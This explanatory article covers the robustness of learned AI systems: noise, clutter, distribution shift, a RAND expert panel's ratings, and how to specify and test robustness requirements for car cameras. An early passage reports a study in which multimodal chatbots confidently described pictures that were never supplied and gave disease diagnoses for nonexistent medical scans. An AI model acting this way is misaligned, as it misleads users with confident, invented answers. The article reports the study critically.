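# Robustness of learned AI systems to noise, clutter and unforeseen circumstances

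## What robustness, clutter and unforeseen circumstances mean

A learned system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Its developers collect past cases, such as labelled photographs of objects, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its answers fit them. Email filters, speech recognisers, driver-assistance cameras and chatbots all work this way. The examples come from particular sensors, places and months, but the finished system is used in other conditions, such as with a scratched lens, in a louder room or on a type of fraud that did not exist a year ago. Its robustness is, loosely, how well it works in such conditions.

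Researchers define robustness more precisely in different ways. Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues (2022) summarised 380 papers in *A.I. Robustness* and concluded that the field has no settled notion of the term. They report a general definition, that a model's performance should not depend much on errors in its parameters (the numbers set by training). This concerns the model's internals more than its surroundings. RAND, an American nonprofit research organisation, offers a definition better suited to deployed systems. In *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021) studied for the US Air Force where AI might help to plan and direct operations. They define robustness as "the ability to produce reasonable outputs and/or fail gracefully under unanticipated circumstances", and their panel of AI experts went on to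 rate it very highly.

The second half of that definition matters as much as the first. A camera system is robust if it reads a mud-spattered road sign correctly, or if it reports that the sign is unreadable and leaves the decision to the driver.

### Robust and sound

Walsh and colleagues contrast robustness with soundness. A sound system never gives a wrong answer to a well-formed input, but it can still mishandle a malformed one. For example, a program may use a correct formula to compute a drug dose from body weight in kilograms. If a nurse enters the weight in pounds, the program returns a dose that is about 2.2 times too high but doesn't look odd. A robust version would compare the entry with the patient's last recorded weight and ask the nurse to confirm it if the two differed greatly.

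Soundness depends on what counts as wrong. Walsh and colleagues gave AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, the top mark of 4 for soundness because it can only recommend legal moves. They gave it 0 for robustness because what it learns in one game does not carry over to another. That stretches their definition of robustness a little, since it describes a lack of generality more than a failure to cope with surprise. Their comment on iterated-width planning, a search method that tries out actions in a simulator, fits the definition better. They say its operators can sometimes flag a situation that breaks the simulator and ask for human advice.

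Chatbots that accept images can give a well-formed answer to a malformed input. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 questions about pictures without supplying the pictures. Across 20 categories of question, the models on average described details of the missing picture, with no sign of doubt, more than 60% of the time. When prompts included the extra instructions that evaluators commonly add, most models did so in 90 to 100% of cases. The team also asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from medical images that didn't exist, 200 times for each of five image types. "Normal" was among the most frequent answers, but more answers in total were diagnoses of disease, including heart attack and melanoma.

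In ordinary use, a failed upload produces this same input, a prompt with its picture missing. The models also make errors on pictures that do arrive, but a missing picture is a separate fault that can be fixed by checking that a picture is there. Asadi and colleagues saw higher rates in some newer models than in their predecessors, so a later version does not guarantee improvement.

### Noise, clutter, missing data and shift

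Sensor noise is random error that a sensor adds to what it measures. One example is the grain in a phone photograph of a dark room. If you take the picture twice, the specks fall in different places.

Environmental clutter consists of signals from other processes in the surroundings that mix with or hide the signal of interest. In a crowded restaurant, a phone's voice assistant picks up people at the next table as well as its owner, even when the microphone works perfectly.

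Engineers compare a signal with its noise using the signal-to-noise ratio, which is the power of the wanted signal divided by the power of the noise. For a reading that fluctuates around an average, power means variance, the average squared distance from that average. Engineers usually express the ratio in decibels by taking ten times its base-10 logarithm, so a ratio of 100 is 20 decibels, a ratio of 1 is 0 and a ratio of one quarter is about −6.

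Walsh and colleagues treat clutter and noise as a single characteristic of a problem. They liken it to this ratio and to the rate of false alarms, but warn that neither measure always applies. For example, clutter such as a flock of geese can return a strong, clean radar echo, and the echo's power matters less than its resemblance to an aircraft's.

Missing data are readings that never arrive, such as a blank in a form or a night without reports from a weather station. One risk is that software fills the gap with something plausible. Another is that gaps seldom fall at random, so a model trained on the remaining data usually learns a skewed picture. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give the example of remote sensors that malfunction at different rates, so that the collected data over-represent some parts of the observed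 area.

Distribution shift is a difference between a model's training distribution and the conditions in which people use it. The training distribution is the range of inputs and outcomes the model learned from, and how often each occurred. *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009) opens with a spam filter that took a few years to build, during which the spam changed. Every message reaches the filter complete and legible, but the mix of messages is different, which can't be seen from any single message.

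These categories overlap. Dust gathering on a lens disturbs each picture and, over a month, also moves the whole stream of pictures away from the training distribution. These problems all arise by accident, whereas an attacker searches for the small change to an input that will do the most harm. Tocchetti and colleagues therefore separate adversarial from natural robustness.

### Rare circumstances and unlisted ones

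A circumstance can be absent from the training data because it seldom happens or because nobody thought of it. Fog in a city that gets it once a year is foreseen but rare. Designers can list it, estimate its frequency, and collect or simulate examples. They need to do this because ordinary data collection will yield too few. If fog appears in one image in 10,000, a training set of 50,000 images will contain about five images of fog.

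Tocchetti and colleagues mention a Tesla driving system that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light. An engineer may have considered the moon, but lists of road hazards tend to leave such things out. Nobody can estimate the frequency of a circumstance that is not on the list, or write a test for it. Once somebody reports the circumstance, it can be added to the list and is then rare rather than unforeseen. For circumstances that remain unlisted, designers can give the system a general way to recognise inputs unlike its training data, and a safe response to them. This safeguard can fail because a circumstance that nobody listed may still resemble the training data. In a camera image, a low moon is a round yellow light at about the height of a traffic signal.

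### Three ways in which a data source can change

To say precisely what has shifted, write the source of the data as p(x, y), the probability that an input x and an outcome y occur together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues define dataset shift, their name for distribution shift, as any difference between this joint distribution in training and in use. It factors in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

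Here p(x) is how often each input occurs, and p(y) is how often each outcome occurs. The expression p(y | x), read "p of y given x", is the probability of an outcome once the input is known, and p(x | y) is the probability of an input once the outcome is known.

A shift in the inputs, or covariate shift, changes p(x) but leaves p(y | x) unchanged. Suppose a model learns during a mild winter to predict ice on a road from temperature and humidity. In a hard winter, cold mornings are more common, but the chance of ice at a given temperature and humidity is the same. Storkey, in the opening chapter of Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues' book, argues that such a shift does no harm if the model has the true p(y | x). It does harm when the model is too simple to express the true relation. For example, a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve very well but be far off elsewhere.

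The definition of covariate shift is easy to misapply. It requires p(y | x) to stay the same at every x, so the best boundary between two classes should stay the same too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues give an example in which the boundary moves because the readings of one class now centre on 0.5 instead of 1.5, but that change also alters p(y | x).

A shift in the outcome frequencies, also called prior probability shift or label shift, changes p(y) but leaves p(x | y) unchanged. In flu season, more of the patients in a waiting room have flu, but flu produces the same symptoms as before. A patient with those symptoms is therefore more likely to have flu. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have both a fever and a cough. For a patient with both symptoms, the probability of flu is about 30% when 5% of all patients have flu, and about 84% when 40% do.

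A shift in the relation, or concept shift, changes p(y | x). A text message asking for a small fee to release a parcel was once usually genuine, but then criminals copied the wording, so the same x now goes with a different y. Moreno-Torres and colleagues call this the hardest of the three shifts. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) gives the extreme case, a two-class task in which the probabilities of the classes swap at every input, so that the old and new tasks contradict each other. More generally, *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) states that no system can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

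Researchers have long used these terms inconsistently. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found half a dozen names for dataset shift, and one earlier paper that defined covariate shift by a change in p(y | x), the reverse of the usual meaning. Researchers are still working on the definitions. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) pairs inputs from the old and new settings by optimal transport, a method that matches two distributions with the smallest total distance between matched points, and then compares the outcomes within each pair.

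### A worked example: lost information and a wrong rule

Suppose a sensor on a machine turns the sound of a bearing into a single number. Healthy bearings average −1 and worn ones +1. Both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes are equally common. The learned rule puts the threshold at 0 and calls anything above it worn. Each class average lies one standard deviation from the threshold, and 15.9% of a bell curve lies beyond that distance on one side, so the rule errs 15.9% of the time. (All the figures in this example are arithmetic.)

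Now the sensor deteriorates and adds independent noise of variance 3. Variances of independent quantities add, so each class has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of 2. The class averages are unchanged but now lie only half a standard deviation from the threshold, and the error rises to 30.9%. If the difference between the classes counts as the signal (variance 1) and the spread within them as the noise, the signal-to-noise ratio has dropped from 1 to one quarter. Moving the threshold does not help, because the two curves have the same shape and still cross at 0. A threshold at 1, for example, would misclassify fewer healthy bearings but miss half of the worn ones, for an overall error of 32.9%. A neural network would do no better, since no rule based on this one reading alone can have an error below 30.9%.

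Suppose instead that the sensor is still as precise but has slipped, so every reading is 1 too high. Healthy bearings now average 0 and worn ones 2. With the threshold still at 0, the rule flags half of the healthy bearings and misses 2.3% of the worn ones, for an error of 26.1%. Moving the threshold to 1 brings the error back to 15.9%.

A change in the outcome frequencies has yet another effect. Suppose the sensor works perfectly while worn bearings rise from half of all cases to 80%. The old rule still errs 15.9% of the time, so the change can't be detected from its error rate. However, a threshold of about −0.69 would lower the error rate to 11.2%.

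| What changes | Error with threshold at 0 | Best threshold | Error at best threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15.9% | 0 | 15.9% |
| Added noise of variance 3 | 30.9% | 0 | 30.9% |
| Every reading 1 too high | 26.1% | 1 | 15.9% |
| Worn bearings rise to 80% of cases | 15.9% | −0.69 | 11.2% |

The formal types of shift alone do not distinguish the noisy sensor from the slipped one, because both faults change p(x) and p(y | x) and leave p(y) unchanged. Moreno-Torres and colleagues consider a joint change in p(x) and p(y | x) rare, and currently impossible to solve, in problems where the inputs determine the class. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) disputes that such changes are rare and points out that moving all the data in one direction can cause one. The problem can also be solved if the size of the offset is known, by subtracting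 the offset from the data.

The two faults differ in the last column of the table. Noise destroys information that only a better or additional measurement can recover. The offset destroys no information but makes the learned rule wrong, so the remedy is to correct the readings or the rule. With noise, the model's stated confidence also needs correcting, because a reading of 1 used to mean an 88% chance of a worn bearing and now means 62% with the noisy sensor.

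The right remedy therefore depends on the cause, which may not be obvious from the readings alone. Suppose the average reading rises from 0 to 0.5. If the sensor has slipped by that amount, the threshold should go up to 0.5. If the sensor is fine and worn bearings now make up three quarters of all cases, the average rises just as much, but the best threshold goes down to about −0.55. Measuring enough bearings known to be healthy would distinguish the two causes, because their readings average −0.5 if the sensor has slipped and −1 if it has not.

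## Why a panel of AI experts rated robustness so highly

In 2019 the US Air Force Research Laboratory asked RAND where AI could help officers plan and direct air operations. Programs had recently outplayed the best humans at go and poker, but few AI systems had entered military use. Walsh and colleagues started from the idea that different kinds of difficulty call for different strengths in a system. They listed ten characteristics that make a problem hard, such as clutter or a shortage of data, and eight capabilities that a system may have, such as robustness or the ability to learn.

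They then needed to know which capabilities matter most for which characteristics. The research literature had no agreed answer, so they asked a panel of AI researchers.

### How the panel worked

The panel followed the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions more than once and see a summary of everyone's answers in between. In round 1, each expert rated the 80 pairs of one characteristic and one capability. For example, they rated how important data efficiency is for a problem with a high operational tempo, meaning one that leaves little time to decide. They used a scale from 1 to 9, where 7 to 9 meant "extremely important", and explained their ratings in writing. In round 2, they looked at charts of the group's ratings, read summaries of the reasons and discussed both online. In round 3, they could change their ratings.

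Walsh and colleagues invited 60 people (50 according to the first volume of their study), of whom 49 took part in round 1, 38 in round 2 and 25 in round 3. Twenty of the 49 worked at federally funded research centres, a group that includes the RAND division behind the study. Another 12 came from government laboratories, 6 from universities, 6 from the armed forces and 5 from industry. Some participants skipped questions, so the team received 5,270 of a possible 5,920 ratings in rounds 1 and 3.

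The team took the median rating as the group's view of each pair and then checked whether that median hid a split. They measured the distance between the 30th and the 70th percentile of the ratings, which is the width of the middle 40%. If this width was greater than a threshold, they recorded a disagreement:

threshold = 2.35 + 1.5 × (distance of the median from 5, the centre of the scale)

A median of 8 is 3 points from the centre, so its threshold is 2.35 + 1.5 × 3 = 6.85, on a scale only 8 points wide. The team would record a disagreement at this median only if about a third of the experts chose 1 or 2 while half chose 8 or 9. At a median of 5 the threshold is 2.35, so a middle 40% of ratings that runs from 3 to 6 is wide enough to count as a disagreement.

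The test is therefore lenient towards high medians. Suppose 13 of 25 experts rate a capability 8 and the other 12 rate it 3, which means "not important". The median is 8 and the width is 5, so by this formula the group finds the capability extremely important without disagreement. (This is arithmetic; no pair in the study is known to have split this way.)

Disagreement fell from 8 pairs after round 1 to 3 after round 3. Walsh and colleagues read this as growing consensus, but half the panel had left by then, so the drop may partly reflect dissenters leaving rather than changing their minds.

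### What the panel asked for

After round 1, 36 of the 80 pairs had a median rating above 6.5, which counts as "extremely important". The group's ratings barely changed after that. Robustness appeared in more of those 36 pairs than any other capability.

| Capability | Meaning | Characteristics, out of ten, for which it was extremely important |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Reasonable outputs or graceful failure in unanticipated circumstances | 9 |
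| Assuredness | An expert can establish that the system works as intended | 7 |
| Learning | The system improves with training or experience | 6 |
| Data efficiency | The system needs few examples | 4 |
| Explainability | An expert can understand why the system gives its outputs | 4 |
| Computational efficiency | Time and memory grow slowly with the size of the problem | 3 |
| Soundness | The system never gives a wrong answer to a well-formed input | 2 |
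| Optimality | The system gives the best possible answer by a stated measure | 1 |

Walsh and colleagues show the medians as colours in a grid rather than as numbers, so this count is a better guide to the panel's view than any single rating's exact value. Robustness fell short for only one characteristic, low reducibility, meaning that the problem can't be split into parts and solved separately. For such problems the panel asked only for assuredness.

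Assuredness probably ranks second because a robust system is of limited use to a commander who can't tell that it is robust. On clutter, 15 experts wrote that testing can establish whether a system suits different kinds of noise. Three doubted this because a system may work as intended and still produce bad results from noisy inputs.

### The reasons behind the robustness ratings

The team grouped the written comments from round 1 by theme. The table gives the most common reason for each characteristic and the number of experts who offered it.

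| Problem characteristic | Why robustness matters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Clutter and noise | It is essential in noisy environments | 19 |
| Incomplete information | The system must deal with unknowns | 18 |
| Changing environment | The system must adapt to change | 15 |
| Unpredictable results of actions | Unexpected outcomes will follow | 15 |
| High stakes | Catastrophic failure is unacceptable | 15 |
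| Complexity | Complex problems bring unanticipated circumstances | 12 |
| Scarce data | The data probably leave gaps in the range of inputs | 11 |
| Unclear goals | The system must work for a range of possible goals | 10 |
| High tempo | A person may have no time to check the output | 8 |
| Low reducibility | Stable behaviour is harder when the parts interact | 8 |

These numbers count comments, not votes. In the bottom row, every recorded comment about robustness and low reducibility came with a high rating, but the group's median rating was still below "extremely important". Experts with strong views may have been more likely to comment.

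The most popular reason, that robustness is essential in noisy environments, nearly repeats the rating. The bearing sensor described earlier shows why robustness matters there. Once the sensor became noisy, no rule based on its reading alone could restore the old error rate, because the noise had destroyed information. A robust system can still fail gracefully in that position by reporting that it is less sure than before, so that an engineer can take a second measurement.

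The comments on high tempo rest on a different argument, that people have less time to catch a program's mistakes. Walsh and colleagues give routine resupply every two weeks as an example of a slow task. If a program proposes sending winter clothing to a desert base, an officer has days to notice, and that check makes the resupply process robust even though the program isn't. In missile defence, another of their examples, the response must come within minutes of detecting the threat, which leaves little time for such a check. Two experts added that at high tempo there may be no time to repair a brittle system.

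Four experts rated robustness only moderately important at high tempo, because a fast task may be narrow. A factory camera that inspects the same type of bottle cap twenty times a second rarely encounters anything unexpected. Missile defence is also fast, but an opponent tries to create unexpected situations. The two views are compatible because both tasks are too fast for a human to check, but only the missile crew is likely to need that check often.

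Another four experts gave robustness a middling rating where data are scarce, because they thought nobody could build a robust model from so little. They were judging feasibility, though the team had asked about importance. The 11 who rated robustness extremely important cited the same shortage. A model trained on a few dozen rescue missions, none of them at sea, has a large gap in its training data, which makes robustness both more necessary and harder to achieve.

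### Why learning divided the panel and optimality dropped out

The experts disagreed about how important learning is in clutter. Fourteen thought it extremely important because a learning system can pick up statistical regularities in a noisy environment. Two more said the system must keep learning in use because designers may be unable to anticipate the noise. Five thought learning in clutter unimportant or even risky, partly because of overfitting, which means learning chance patterns in the training data as if they were real.

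Both sides can be right, because learning in clutter is dangerous with few examples but much safer with many. Suppose a model learns to tell tanks from trucks using 10 photographs, and each photograph has 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no details, such as whether a certain pixel is bright. The probability that one such detail matches all ten labels by chance is 1 in 1,024, so among 1,000 independent details, about one will look like a perfect clue. With 20 photographs, the probability for each detail drops to about one in a million, and a false clue becomes very unlikely.

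The comments on data efficiency are consistent with the high rating for robustness. Fourteen experts said that more data typically has to be collected when the data is noisy, and three warned that a system that learns quickly from clean data can settle just as quickly on a bad answer in noisy data. The panel's median rating for learning in clutter stayed in the top range despite the objections.

The panel rated optimality less highly, calling it extremely important only for problems with high stakes. Even there, six experts said a useful output need not be the best one. For complex problems, 22 experts called optimality unobtainable, and for fast ones, 20 said there may be no time to find the best answer. Nineteen said optimality is meaningless when the goals are unclear, because there is no agreed measure of "best".

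Twelve experts also said that heavy noise makes optimality impossible, which is too strong a claim. With the noisy bearing sensor, a threshold at 0 was still the best possible rule, although it was wrong 30.9% of the time. Two panellists made this point about clutter, writing that designers can build a system to cope with noise optimally.

A better argument against optimality is that the best rule for one set of conditions can be a poor rule for another. When worn bearings made up 80% of cases, the best threshold was about −0.69, with an error of 11.2%. If the share of worn bearings then returns to half, that threshold errs 21.2% of the time. The plain threshold at 0 errs 15.9% of the time in both conditions, and indeed at any mix of healthy and worn bearings. An engineer who knows the mix should choose −0.69, while one who can't predict it has good reason to accept a somewhat higher error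 and stay at 0. (These figures are arithmetic too.)

### What existing systems offered

Walsh and colleagues also scored ten AI systems on each capability, from 0 for absent to 4 for present to a large extent. The scores are informed opinions, not test results, and are based on source code, published descriptions and an interview with a RAND researcher who knew the system.

The lowest scores for robustness went to two systems built on neural networks. Deep Q-learning, which learns the value of each possible action by trial and error, got 0 because it can break or recommend nonsense in a novel situation. The chess program AlphaZero also got 0. Alpha-beta pruning, an older chess method that looks ahead and skips lines of play a sensible opponent would never allow, got 2 because it is as general as the model and rules of thumb people give it. Iterated-width planning got 3, the highest score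 of the ten, because it is as robust as the simulator it relies on. The other six systems scored 1 or 2.

The four systems that learn averaged 0.8 for robustness, and the six that don't averaged 2. Walsh and colleagues call these averages similar, which is hard to accept when they differ by more than a point on a four-point scale. With so few systems, though, the gap could easily depend on which ones the team happened to choose.

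The team scored problems in the same way. Chess got 0 for clutter, since both players see the whole board perfectly. Airborne sensor management got 3. An officer aboard a radar aircraft controls the sensors that detect, track and identify other aircraft, while weather degrades the signals and opponents use jamming and stealth. Of the ten games and test environments the team examined, nine scored 0 for clutter and the computer game StarCraft II scored 1. Ten military planning and control tasks averaged 2.2. AI researchers had mostly been demonstrating their systems on problems without the clutter that officers face.

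To match systems with problems, the team multiplied each problem score by the relevant capability score and added the products for the 36 "extremely important" pairs. Robustness matters for high tempo, which scores 3 for chess, and for complexity, which scores 2. Alpha-beta pruning has a robustness score of 2, so it gets 3 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 10 points for robustness, while AlphaZero gets none. Across all capabilities, alpha-beta pruning totals 85 points for chess and AlphaZero totals 33.

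AlphaZero is the stronger chess player, and Walsh and colleagues admit that the result is counterintuitive. They reply that their method is meant for real-world tasks, where it matters more that a system can be explained and verified. This is a fair defence of the points for explainability, but a weaker one of the points for robustness. The rules of chess never change and every position is fully visible, so the program faces hardly anything unforeseen. The method still awards the robustness points because the panel rated high tempo in general, and the formula can't tell whether a fast task involves surprises. The four experts who said that high tempo may mean a narrow task had identified this weakness.

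The panel's priorities also differed from what research programmes measured. Walsh and colleagues collected 241 metrics, dating from 2014 to 2020, from 30 programmes of DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. Of the metrics of system performance, 44% measured soundness, 18% optimality and only 10% robustness. A third of the programmes had at least one robustness metric, compared with about half for soundness and about half for optimality. The two team members who sorted the metrics disagreed widely at first, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the order is nearly the reverse of the panel's.

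The team offers two explanations. Academic researchers traditionally compare systems by accuracy, and most accuracy measures fall under soundness or optimality. Robustness also takes more work to measure, because testers must run a system under many conditions and usually start with a few. Walsh and colleagues advised the Air Force to invest in robustness and assuredness, which many of its tasks need and which were not yet available. They also advised combining methods, partly because only a combined system coped with noise in their own sensing experiment.

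### How much weight the ratings can bear

The high rating follows partly from RAND's definition of robustness, because several of the ten characteristics inherently produce unanticipated circumstances. In a fast-changing environment, for example, situations soon stop resembling earlier ones, so an expert could hardly call robustness unimportant. The ratings for high tempo and high stakes are more informative, because a fast or dangerous task need not be a surprising one. The experts needed another reason to rate robustness highly for these, such as the lack of time for a human check or the harm from a catastrophic failure.

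The panel also treated feasibility unevenly. Many experts marked optimality down because they thought it unobtainable, but only a few marked robustness down for that reason. Optimality might have scored higher if all the experts had rated importance alone, and robustness might have scored lower if they had all considered feasibility, especially where data are scarce. The ratings therefore identify a need for robustness but don't show that it can be achieved.

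The experts also didn't have to choose between capabilities. They could give all eight a 9 for every problem, whereas a developer with a fixed budget has to decide whether to spend the next month on robustness or speed. The panel was still selective, since fewer than half of the capability-problem pairs reached the top range. But a hospital can't use the ratings to decide how much everyday accuracy to give up for better behaviour on a damaged scan.

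Walsh and colleagues did not select the participants at random, and most worked in military settings. They say the results apply best to military uses of AI. The written reasons apply more widely than the ratings, because scarce data and hurried decisions cause the same trouble in an emergency ward as in an operations centre. The loss of half the panel weakens the claim of consensus more than it weakens the findings on robustness. The 36 top-rated pairs already stood out in round 1, when all 49 experts took part, and the medians barely changed afterwards.

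The system scores are more dated than the panel's ratings, which concern problems rather than particular programs. None of the ten systems is a chatbot or other large language model. Today's chatbots accept a far wider range of inputs than AlphaZero, so its score of 0 doesn't automatically apply to them. They have other weaknesses, such as confidently describing missing pictures, as reported earlier, and their robustness needs separate testing.

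*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) reports a newer three-round Delphi study with a larger panel and a different question. In late 2025, 272 international experts rated 24 AI risks by the probability and severity of harm, among other things. Burnham's article for the business school MIT Sloan lists the five risks with the highest expected severity: dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false or misleading information.

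Poor robustness can contribute to false information, but the other four risks mostly concern what people or capable systems might do with AI that works well. A robust program for planning cyberattacks would be more dangerous than a brittle one. This is consistent with the RAND panel's ratings, because its members rated what a system needs in order to do a task, not which harms from AI would be worst. Robustness can be necessary for almost every demanding use of AI and still not reduce some of the gravest risks.

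## Specifying the conditions a system must withstand

Engineers can't test whether a system is robust until someone specifies what it must keep doing and under which conditions. In *Lost in Vagueness*, Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) divide this into two questions: which aspect of performance must stay stable, and which disturbances must the system withstand? Many definitions answer neither question. One standard the EU has adopted describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances, which no finite number of tests could confirm.

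A car's camera might have to detect pedestrians at a crossing in time for the car to brake. To turn "the camera must be robust" into a requirement that can be checked, the developers state the operating conditions, list what could disturb the camera, set a range of severity for each disturbance, state the largest acceptable loss of performance at each severity, and state what the car must do outside those ranges.

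### From operating conditions to numbers

Carmakers call the operating conditions the operational design domain. For the crossing camera, these might be town streets with a speed limit of 50 km/h, day and night, in fog with at least 100 metres of visibility. Developers can use an existing format, since *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) lists a British specification from 2020 and an international one from 2023.

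The stated operating conditions determine which failures count as breaches of a system's requirements. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) describes tests of YOLOv5s, an off-the-shelf object detector, on scenes with pedestrians. The detector missed children, and the team counted this as a breach because the stated conditions included them. When the detector failed in fog, the team concluded that they had described visibility too loosely and needed to revise the conditions. Such revisions are useful but open to abuse, because developers could respond to bad results by excluding fog from the operating conditions even though the car would still encounter it on the road.

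The next step is to list noise factors, which are anything that can degrade the camera's picture or hide what the system must detect. Sorting them by source makes gaps in the list easier to notice.

| Source | Example | Possible measure of severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weather | Fog | Visibility in metres |
| Lighting | Unlit street | Brightness in lux |
| Sensor wear | Scratched lens | Share of the lens area scratched |
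| Mounting | Camera knocked out of line | Angle in degrees |
| Transmission | Lost frames | Longest gap in milliseconds |
| Other objects | Parked van in front of a child | Share of the body hidden |

A specification can easily omit factors that come from maintenance rather than the road. *Improving Robustness for ADS* (von Stein, 2025) treats replacing one sensor with another as a source of unexpected inputs. This can happen when a garage fits a slightly different camera after a windscreen repair.

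The developers then set limits for each level of severity. The invented figures below illustrate a possible requirement for fog when the car is 50 metres from the crossing.

| Visibility | Lowest acceptable share of pedestrians detected | Loss compared with clear weather |
|---|---|---|
| Over 1,000 m | 99.5% | None |
| 300 to 1,000 m | 99% | 0.5 percentage points |
| 100 to 300 m | 98% | 1.5 percentage points |
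| Under 100 m | No promised rate; the car must alert the driver and slow down enough to stop within the distance it can see | Not applicable |

A loss of 1.5 points allows four times as many missed pedestrians, 20 per thousand instead of 5. The table sets a minimum detection rate as well as a maximum loss, because a limit on the loss alone would pass a detector that finds 80% of pedestrians in clear weather and 79% in fog. This is a realistic worry, since the detector in *From Failure to Alignment* did not reliably detect adults or children even in the baseline runs.

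The requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, because a detector that always reports a pedestrian never misses one. Which error matters more depends on the use. Tamponi and colleagues point out that a video filter for children should block some harmless videos rather than show a harmful one, while a shop may accept false alerts if the system catches most thieves. Both errors matter in a car, because braking when no one is there risks a collision from behind.

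*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) proposes a single limit on a model's total error, with part of it reserved for robustness failures. This ties the requirement to the failure rate that the whole system can tolerate. However, an average can hide poor performance in rare conditions. Suppose a detector misses 0.5% of pedestrians in ordinary conditions and half of them in thick fog, and one encounter in a thousand happens in thick fog. The overall miss rate rises only from 0.5% to about 0.55%. A separate limit on the miss rate in thick fog would expose the problem.

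### Writing requirements by situation coverage

Situation coverage measures how many of the relevant outside situations a set of tests includes. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025) presents a three-stage method for car cameras that uses the idea earlier, to write the requirements.

The first stage, which produces a table of noise factors, starts from thirty factors that earlier researchers had sorted into five groups: differences between individual cameras, change over time, usage, environment, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. Experts keep the factors that alter the brightness or position of pixels and drop those that only slow the frame rate or lose frames. The table has 22 factors, each with two or three states, such as "normal", "low" and "high" for lens scratches. It also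 records dependencies, for example that scratches and obstructions often occur together.

Leaving lost frames out of the specification is reasonable for judging a single picture but risky for the crossing camera. A car at 50 km/h travels about 7 metres in half a second, so the specification needs a separate requirement for gaps in the video.

In the second stage, the team combines the states within each group and removes impossible combinations, leaving grids of 72, 36, 108, 12 and 24 rows. The usage group has four factors with two states and two with three, which makes 144 combinations. Removing every case in which something hits the vehicle without displacing the camera would leave the 108 that the team reports. The other four grids are the size they would be with no removals, so ruling out impossible combinations saves little work.

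In the third stage, each row becomes a condition attached to a performance requirement. In their example, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions under the conditions in a given row. The rows of the usage grid range from an undamaged camera in the first to one that is displaced, dirty, heavily obstructed and badly scratched in the last.

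The last row is circular because Shahbeigi and colleagues define a "high" level of scratching as one that impairs object detection. The system would have to detect objects correctly when, by definition, its detection is impaired. Measuring scratches by area would avoid this problem. For conditions that no camera could handle, developers could require a safe response instead of a detection rate.

The five grids also have no row for a scratched lens at night, because lens scratches are classed under usage and low light under environment. The factor table omits fog and rain, and Shahbeigi and colleagues say the underlying list omits corner cases such as reflections that create ghost objects. The grids have 252 rows in total, but combining them fully would produce about 80.6 million, and they leave the choice of the most critical rows to future work. Their paper is a proposal with illustrative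 expert judgements, and they ran no tests.

### How sixteen tests can stand in for a thousand

Even a short list of conditions creates too many combinations to test in full. Suppose the developers grade fog, darkness, dirt on the lens, vibration and image compression from 0 (none) to 3 (severe). Five factors at four levels make 1,024 combinations. At an hour each, testing them all would take about 26 working weeks.

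Pairwise coverage takes fewer tests and requires only that every level of each factor occur at least once with every level of each other factor. There are 10 ways to choose two factors out of five, and each choice has 16 pairs of levels, so the tests must cover 160 pairs. Each test covers 10 pairs, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and 16 are enough if the developers choose them well. Each cell in this table is one test, and its three digits are the levels of dirt, vibration and compression.

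| | Darkness 0 | Darkness 1 | Darkness 2 | Darkness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog 0 | 000 | 111 | 222 | 333 |
| Fog 1 | 123 | 032 | 301 | 210 |
| Fog 2 | 231 | 320 | 013 | 102 |
| Fog 3 | 312 | 203 | 130 | 021 |

The bottom right cell shows what is missing. The only test that combines the thickest fog with the deepest darkness has a clean lens, so nobody finds out what happens when the lens is dirty as well. There are 640 possible triples of levels. Each test contains 10 of them, and no triple occurs twice because that would repeat a pair. The 16 tests therefore cover 160 triples and leave 480, or 75%, untested. Covering every triple takes at least 64 tests. (All of this is arithmetic.)

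Whether testing pairs of conditions is enough depends on how the system fails. *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) cites studies in which tests of two- to four-way combinations found more than 90% of software failures. That is encouraging for ordinary programs, where a particular combination of settings often triggers a fault in one branch of the code. A neural network's performance may instead decline gradually as several mild disturbances add up. In one run that *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes, several extreme conditions, together with a tree blocking the view, caused a severe breakdown of the vehicle's perception.

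The approach also had little direct evidence to support it when *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019) reviewed it. Researchers had built manageable sets of situations but had rarely measured how many faults these sets revealed. Another weakness is that developers must divide continuous factors such as fog into levels, and a system can pass at two levels but fail at a value between them.

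Pairwise tests are therefore a good minimum, but they are not enough on their own. The developers of the crossing camera could run the 16 tests, add the three-way combinations that most worry their engineers, such as fog, darkness and dirt, and then test further combinations chosen at random.

### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, deals with harm that occurs even though no part has broken. It covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies", which can lie in the specification or in the system's performance (ISO, 2022). The specification of the crossing camera is insufficient if its developers forgot to mention wheelchair users, and its performance is insufficient if they mentioned them but the camera can't make them out at night.

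An insufficiency does harm only when something in the scene, which the standard calls a triggering condition, activates it. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that for a missed object, the triggering condition includes the object itself and anything that made it harder to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

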